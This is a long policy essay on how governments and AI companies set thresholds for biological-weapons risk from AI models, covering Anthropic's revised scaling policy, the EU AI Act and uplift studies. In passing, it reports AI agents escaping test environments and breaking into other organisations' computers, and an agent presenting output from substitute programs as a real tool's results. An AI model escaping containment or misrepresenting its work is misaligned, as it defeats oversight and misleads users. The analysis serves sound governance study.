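In September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Biden's executive order described almost the same danger in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The Chinese framework is guidance and sets no capability level at which a developer must stop. But the two governments plainly had the same concern, so disagreement about whether the danger exists cannot explain the lack of a joint threshold.

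Rivalry is a better explanation, and it may also be a danger in itself. On 24 September 2026, as presidents Trump and Xi met, Nathan Paxton argued in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* that what each country believes about the other could matter more than what the models can do. American politicians and executives talk about keeping their lead in AI and denying China the gains from it, while also saying that AI might end humanity. Chinese leaders could see this as a threat and become more suspicious of American intentions regarding biological weapons. Each side could then mistake the other's defensive preparations for aggression, which can start an arms race.

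Paxton presents this change in China's view only as a possibility and offers no evidence that it has happened. But his argument exposes a weakness in the Seoul statement, which dealt only with non-state actors. A threshold for help to novices would not reassure a government that feared another government's laboratories.

The day after the meeting, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The incident channel could help the two governments avoid misreading an accident or an attack, which addresses part of Paxton's concern, but it does not require them to agree on which models are too dangerous to release.

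### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the oldest framework. The company had described it as a public promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which omits that promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing safeguards, which include filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft. For models that could help expert teams cause a catastrophe far worse than Covid-19, it promises to extend those safeguards to more uses. It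 recommends that the industry secure its models even against well-funded and well-staffed attackers, but says it cannot commit to this alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a clear lead over its competitors. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe, and it has not yet matched them. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of leading researchers. A model could therefore give a novice serious help with a biological weapon without being capable enough for either promise to apply.

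Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, mainly that the danger to society depends on all developers. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also said that some of the security it had planned for later models might be impossible without government help. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats.

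Another reason was the difficulty of measuring biological risk. Anthropic's models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such a trial ended. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had added safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty gave other companies and governments little reason to do the same.

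The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answered that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on. He credited the company for admitting it in advance, but thought the change would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another and coordinate. This objection uses Anthropic's main argument against it. If safety depends on several companies acting together, each needs to trust the others' promises, and a company that withdraws its promise under competitive pressure weakens that trust.

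In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI took a more favourable view. They pointed out that the old promise had an escape clause in a footnote. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they thought the change made the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely. A pause would have been a costly signal that might have moved governments to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic admitted to high risk while defending a release would attract less attention.

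Anthropic's argument is strongest when a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model, because withholding a second one prevents little further harm. The argument is weaker as a general rule because every company could use it. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had become a serious disadvantage.

### What a voluntary threshold binds

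The old policy did change what Anthropic built. The company says that complying pushed it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and that it introduced them in May 2025, at a reasonable cost, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. The filters exist, and some other companies have introduced similar ones. However, Paxton notes that Anthropic's September 2026 report documented misuse that could support weapons development, some of which its safeguards had not blocked.

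The threshold had much less influence on the decision whether to stop. Williams and Freund describe a perverse incentive for Anthropic not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing it would bring costly safeguards or a pause. The zone of ambiguity makes this worse, because a company that wants to continue can nearly always find some uncertainty in the evidence.

Anthropic could also rewrite the threshold it had to obey. According to its record of changes, in May 2026, three months after version 3.0, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the danger it had in mind more closely. That may have been an improvement.

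The Seoul Commitments did not prevent any of this. In clause IV, Anthropic had promised not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with version 3.0. But the preamble let signatories change their approach if they published their reasons, and Anthropic did so at length. In this case the Commitments secured only an explanation, but it let outsiders see what had changed and argue about it.

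Anthropic's new policy relies on public goals that the company describes as non-binding and grades itself. One was to become at least as good at finding holes in its chemical and biological filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This complicates the view that a company will act carefully only if it has made a promise.

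On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier. In April it had clarified that it was free to pause whether or not its policy required it, and it is equally free to resume. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also set out principles for legislation. He wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong, whereas governments at Seoul had relied on companies being willing.

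## The EU's models with systemic risk

The Seoul Commitments let companies set their own limits on severe risk and change them later, but the European Union made risk assessment a legal duty. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the European Commission has been able to fine the developers of these models since 2 August 2026. The EU defined the class by the effects a model could have on the whole European market and on society, not by biological weapons, although developers have to consider them.

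### How a model enters the class

A model must first be general-purpose. The legal definition, which Springlex's *Article 51* reproduces, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission applies this definition using a rule of thumb based on compute and kind of output.

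Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. An explanatory passage in the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. This wording is almost the same as the Bletchley Declaration's, and it means that the EU's legal test also moves as the best models improve.

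The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Compute is therefore evidence of capability, not the test itself. In the first section's examples, the model with 400 billion parameters (3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) would be in the class unless its developer could show otherwise. The model with 70 billion parameters (6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) would be outside it unless someone showed that its capabilities were high enough.

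A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Since developers can estimate compute in advance, they often have to notify it before training is finished. The developer may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on what the model can do, so a company cannot rely on having few customers or good intentions. The developer must meet its obligations while the Commission considers the argument.

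The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It uses a list of criteria, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
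- results on benchmarks, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

A developer can ask the European Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. In preliminary remarks on AI agents, the Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. That could matter for biology, since an agent that operates design software or laboratory equipment may give more help than its size suggests.

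The mention of biological sequences shows that the drafters had considered DNA and protein models, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The larger version of Evo 2 used 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold, and probably would not qualify as general-purpose because it does not generate language. The criterion is more useful for mixed models. The hypothetical model from the discussion of Biden's order, trained with 10²⁵ operations on 60% text and 40% DNA, was not covered by either American threshold. Its compute is exactly at the level above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and the Commission could designate it even if its compute were slightly lower.

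### A class built on the market

The EU's justification for regulating these models follows partly from its legal powers. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state but give the Union wide powers to regulate its internal market. European legislators fitted biological testing into a law about products, while Biden had relied on a law about military supply.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect may come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the products other companies build on the model.

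A class defined by weapons risk would contain different models from the EU's. Suppose that thousands of European employers relied on a widely used model to sort job applications, and that the model could not help anyone make a weapon. The Commission could designate it because of its reach, but Biden's definition would have excluded it unless it posed some other serious danger to security, the economy or public health or safety. The EU's definition also fits some harms better than others. It describes harm that spreads through the value chain, as when a hidden bias in one model passes into every product built on it. A pandemic would plainly harm public health, but an attacker would need only one copy of a model and no value chain to cause it, so lawyers could dispute whether the definition covers that risk.

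The EU's broad definition helps a regulator because the class would still have other reasons to exist if later trials showed that chatbots gave novices no useful help with biology. A class justified only by that help would lose much of its purpose. The broad definition also addresses some of the criticism that the Bletchley summit's agenda was too narrow. But it means that one small office has to divide its attention between biology and many other subjects.

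The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It still covers a chatbot on public sale if an army also buys it, but it would not cover a system that a defence ministry ran only for its own weapons research. Like the ministers at Seoul, the EU addressed help to private attackers but not governments' own programmes.

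### Where biological weapons enter

The Act mentions weapons in Recital 110, an explanatory passage that refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered". The phrase closely follows the voluntary commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023, and the recital cites "international approaches" as having identified the danger. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties. The binding article requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not name any.

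The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk, and developers can follow that chapter to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that the chapter requires developers to assess four risks in every case: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A company could satisfy the Seoul Commitments, but not the Code, with a framework that ignored biology.

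The Code's definition of CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious people or significantly increase the harm those people could do. It therefore includes help to experts who already know how to make a weapon, whereas Biden's example covered only help to "non-experts".

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. For each model it then works through the following steps, here applied to biology.

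1. **Identification.** CBRN is on the list automatically. The company describes scenarios in which its model could contribute to harm, for instance by helping a novice plan laboratory work.
2. **Analysis.** The company gathers outside evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests may include question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies, as well as substitutes for tests that would need classified material. Independent outsiders must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified testers and found none.
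3. **Judgement.** The company compares the result with levels of risk that it set in advance. These must normally be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company also has to leave a safety margin.
4. **Mitigation.** If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards, restricts access or holds the model back, and then assesses it again.
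5. **Decision and report.** The company may proceed only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable. It explains its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and continues to monitor the model after release.

The safety margin can change whether a company may release a model. Using the earlier figures, suppose a company decides that a model must not double a novice's chance of completing a weapons project from 0.5% to 1%. Its tests give an estimate of 0.9%. Under the Seoul Commitments, the company could release the model because the estimate is below its limit. If its safety margin under the Code is 0.2 percentage points, the highest acceptable estimate is 0.8%, so the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.

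But the company chooses both the limit and the margin. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless simpler ones can conclusively rule the risk out. In biology, even state-of-the-art tests leave the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described, so uplift remains hard to measure despite the legal duty to assess it. The Code does add an official reviewer who can question the company's judgement, which the Seoul Commitments lacked.

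The Code also covers who inside a company is responsible for that judgement. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four kinds of responsibility: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that it is managed effectively. The company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could weaken the perverse incentive that Williams and Freund described at Anthropic. A reviewer with separate responsibility has less reason to avoid bad news, though the company still pays the reviewer's salary.

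### Who signed

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the others are small or make only image models, so the Safety and Security chapter may never apply to them. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. It now has to give one to the AI Office for any model with systemic risk, although the public may see only a summary.

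xAI signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter but not its chapters on transparency and copyright. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Meta refused to sign any of the Code. The company argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list of signatories.

A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act and must show some other way that it complies. According to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company also loses the legal certainty that signatories get. Refusing therefore frees a company from much less than it did at Seoul, where a company that did not sign had promised nothing.

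### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations for new models began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, 2025). For the first year, the Commission could only talk to developers about compliance. It still calls such talks its "first tool of choice" in its own account of the change.

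Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Biden's order granted no such powers and the British institute had none, although the EU does not require permission before release. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

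The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and covered transparency and copyright.

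It is less clear whether the requests were binding. Mondaq calls requests to model developers legally binding, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had said they would become mandatory in August. But Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled these requests "Simple request for information", a term that elsewhere in the Act means a request that a company may decline to answer. In either case, a company can be fined for giving incorrect or misleading answers.

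The Commission's next step concerned cyberattacks. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. In October the Commission asked both companies about these incidents, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission sent more questions in early November. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

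On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defence, because the Act's definition excludes models that developers use only for research before release. A Commission official told journalists that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This interpretation works tolerably for a cyberattack, which investigators can often trace and stop. It would work badly for a biological accident involving an unreleased model, because people might already be ill by the time anything affected the market.

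No enforcement so far has concerned biological risk. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Virkkunen has said present risks lie mainly in cybersecurity and biological weapons are a more serious possibility for the future. The scientific panel did discuss its first work on CBRN risks on 23 November, alongside evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

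Staffing may be the tighter limit. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Checking a company's claims about biological uplift takes specialists whom the companies and Britain's institute also want to hire.

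### Is 10²⁵ too low?

When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission expected the threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above the line, and the number has certainly risen since. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises the threshold as static, because the training compute of the leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer that used 10²⁵ operations for its best model in December 2023 would use, three years later,

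10²⁵ × 2⁶ = 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A model just above the threshold would then have less than a sixtieth of the leading model's compute. The legal test requires a model to match the most advanced ones, and it would be hard to say that such a model does. In their study for the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The law requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no formula or timetable. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. For now, a developer whose model has fallen behind the state of the art must argue for an exemption itself.

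Keeping the current threshold is easier to defend if its purpose is to find dangerous models rather than leading ones, because better algorithms make models more capable for the same amount of computation. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, as Amodei estimated in 2023, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is about as capable as one trained with 8 × 10²⁶ in 2023, far more than any developer used then. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would therefore exclude models considerably more capable than those that first worried legislators.

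Other models may be dangerous yet stay below both numbers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that the Act's threshold does not count compute used after training, when a model answers questions. He suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that computes for longer on each answer.

Further training leaves a similar gap. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For the model with 400 billion parameters, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra training on phage genomes that prepared Evo to design viruses took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a four-millionth of that threshold. Someone could therefore download the larger model, train it on dangerous biological data and change what it can do without taking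 on a developer's duties. The original developer would still have duties, because the Act does not exempt open models with systemic risk from them, but it could not recall the copies.

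## The first models treated as past a biological threshold

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to set limits on CBRN risk, but the companies still judge whether a model has reached those limits. Two American companies first made that judgement in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse, and in July, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models could help a beginner make a weapon, though neither had shown that its model could. Experiments published since then have not settled whether the danger was real.

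### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic's policy at the time called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The threshold for ASL-3 was CBRN-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines CBRN-3 as the ability to "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. An undergraduate degree in science or engineering counts as a basic STEM background. Anthropic compared the model's help with what people could achieve using the tools available in 2023.

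Despite its name, the threshold was in practice mostly about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own, and it relied on a US government agency for nuclear and radiological ones. Anthropic described seven biological tests for this threshold in Claude Opus 4's system card, the report it issued with the model.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| People write a plan for acquiring a weapon, with or without the model | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
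| Biosecurity specialists question the model for three days | The specialists' judgement | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but still critical errors |
| The model works through two long virology tasks as an agent | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% points to it | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, as its predecessor already was |
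| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% (27) | Better than experts on 17 |
| The model designs DNA that would work and also pass a supplier's screening | Both, for at least one pathogen | One or the other, never both |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Claude Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one virology task, but on weapons knowledge it did slightly worse than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 questions.

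Only the planning trial measured uplift. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write their plans, which the consultancy Deloitte graded. People with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, compared with 42% for those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for those who had the larger Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The Claude Opus 4 group's average was about 2.5 times that of the internet-only group. This ratio was below Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule the capability out. The trend was another reason for caution, since the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been only 1.53.

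The trial was too small to support a firmer conclusion. Anthropic attached a margin of 13 percentage points to both the 25% and the 63%. If both averages were wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as

50 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.3

or as high as

76 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.3

These are extreme cases, but they fall on either side of both of Anthropic's thresholds. The upper threshold of 5 was also unreachable, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would have been only four times as high. The trial could therefore have ruled out the risk from a model but could hardly have established it, at least by this ratio.

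A score of 63% also does not mean a 63% chance of success. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, and Anthropic warned that written plans are a much weaker guide to real attacks because they leave out hands-on skill, materials and persistence. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision. Anthropic claimed only that it was uncertain whether the model was dangerous, and the tests support that much better than they would support a claim that it was.

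The new safeguards included separate language models that monitor each conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of answers, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic designed this monitoring to stop long exchanges that could guide someone through a project, not to block single facts that anyone can look up. It let some vetted organisations apply for exemptions, and added protection against theft of the model's parameters. Anthropic kept the ordinary safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4, which had lower scores.

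### ChatGPT agent and "High" capability

ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had placed in the "High" category for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) defines the threshold as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

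OpenAI evaluated the agent with question sets and by having specialists try it. It did not report a trial comparing people who used the agent with people who did not. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

The agent's results on the question sets were mixed. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's earlier models but scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. On questions about tacit knowledge, it scored above 63%, ahead of about four in five PhD-level experts, but below the 80% that experts reached by consensus. In virology troubleshooting, it did no better than older models, all of which, including GPT-4o from 2024, exceeded the human average of 40%.

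The agent's main advantage was finding and combining sources. SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that required a thorough search of the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. But on 15 hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent failed, as o3 had. In another task, it could not install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's.

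Seven specialists then spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skill and judgement, and some of the wrong details it gave could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. These findings fit poorly with a threshold about novices, because the specialists expected more experienced people to benefit most.

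OpenAI's previous models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model across, even if each looked minor. This reasoning guards against a regulator's mistake of approving many small increases and overlooking the total. It also means that OpenAI did not need to see a large gain on any one test. In August 2025, OpenAI treated a version of GPT-5 as "High" too, and gave the same explanation almost word for word.

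The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* called the classification of ChatGPT agent a "significant step" and said it put safety and security first.

### False alarms and missed dangers

The two decisions depended on where the burden of proof lay. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it explained that its policy required the stricter safeguards for any model it had not shown to be far enough below the threshold, even if nobody had shown that the model had reached it. This rule suits the available tests, because a model that fails easy questions is probably not dangerous, so short tests can clear a weak model. Showing that a strong model is dangerous usually takes a long trial with people.

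Suppose a company builds 20 models, 4 of which are dangerous, and its tests sort them as follows.

| | Clearly safe | Unclear | Clearly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 dangerous models | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 harmless models | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If the company adds safeguards only to clearly dangerous models, it covers two of the four dangerous models. If it follows the precautionary rule and adds them to every model that isn't clearly safe, it covers all four but also burdens eight harmless models.

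Whether that is a good exchange depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*

If the loss is a thousand times the cost of safeguards, they are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in a thousand. This rule is easy to defend for a narrow filter because a pandemic could be so destructive, but the argument weakens as the cost, *C*, grows. Anthropic admitted that its filters would sometimes block legitimate questions, and wider filters would block more. Withholding a model altogether would cost far more than either, so a company can consistently accept the rule for filters but reject it for withholding a model.

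Some dangers can still get past the rule, because a test can wrongly class a dangerous model as "clearly safe" and filters can fail. OpenAI warned that its results were only a lower bound on capability, since better prompts, further training or extra software might bring out more.

In the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic later described, hardly any new model can be classed as "clearly safe", and the threshold no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. Anthropic already regarded the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated in May 2025, because an earlier model had beaten the experts. A legislator would therefore be wrong to read "High" or "ASL-3" as a measurement of danger, since either label may mean only that the company has run out of tests that could give reassurance.

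### Known weapons, new weapons and skilled users

Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. CB-1 covers much the same danger as CBRN-3 did. By late 2026, Anthropic treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model could give a skilled team a great deal of help with a known weapon and none with a new one. But deciding where a model falls between these is partly a matter of judgement, which an outsider would find hard to check.

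The margin appears to have narrowed. In 2025 an outside expert spent two days with Claude Opus 4 and found it unlikely to help specialists to a substantially concerning degree. *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model nearly matched leading specialists on a task relating biological sequences to their functions. In a virology trial, people using it averaged 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people using the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6, but any one of those mistakes could still ruin a project.

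Anthropic's report on misuse, published on 10 September 2026, described what skilled users had tried to do. The report covers unusual cases from December 2025 to August 2026, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* lists five biology cases, three about viruses and two about toxins. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* describes the users as scientists.

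In one case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily, among other changes. Anthropic connected the work to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. The filters kept this person from using Anthropic's more capable models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited uplift.

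These cases show that trained people working on dangerous subjects want help from models, but not that anyone was building a weapon. Such research can also lead to vaccines or help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, and Anthropic called the bird flu work clearly dual-use. Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its account. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* reports that Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

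The marginal risk is also uncertain. In the grant case, the intermediary service could use other companies' models when Claude refused, so a refusal by Anthropic alone may not have denied the users much.

Anthropic had previously concentrated on stopping novices from recreating known weapons. In the report, it wrote that its 2025 models had been "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it could not give the same assurance about current ones. It now restricts a wide range of dual-use biology questions in newer models such as Claude Fable 5. This makes false alarms more harmful, because most people who ask expert questions about viruses are presumably researchers with good reasons.

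### Early trials of written plans

Early public experiments on uplift tested only planning. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND published a red-team exercise in which twelve small teams played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Specialists rated how workable the plans were, and their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

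OpenAI published a larger study the same month, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, scoring 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

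The two studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models from 2023 and included no laboratory work. They found no significant difference, but they were too small to rule out a moderate benefit. They do show that the early alarm about chatbots was greater than the evidence justified.

### Beginners who outscored experts

By 2025 models did far better on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped to develop, covers practical problems in virology, often with images. An answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields, and the best model then available outperformed 94% of them. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 57.4%.

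The test format strongly affects these scores. OpenAI reported a human average of 40% on its own set of SecureBio virology questions, nearly twice the experts' average on the stricter test.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices with and without models. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and politics answered biology questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming tasks, usually one each, either with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

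Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a large, roughly 3.4-fold increase. The researchers describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate with the models (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

Novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%.

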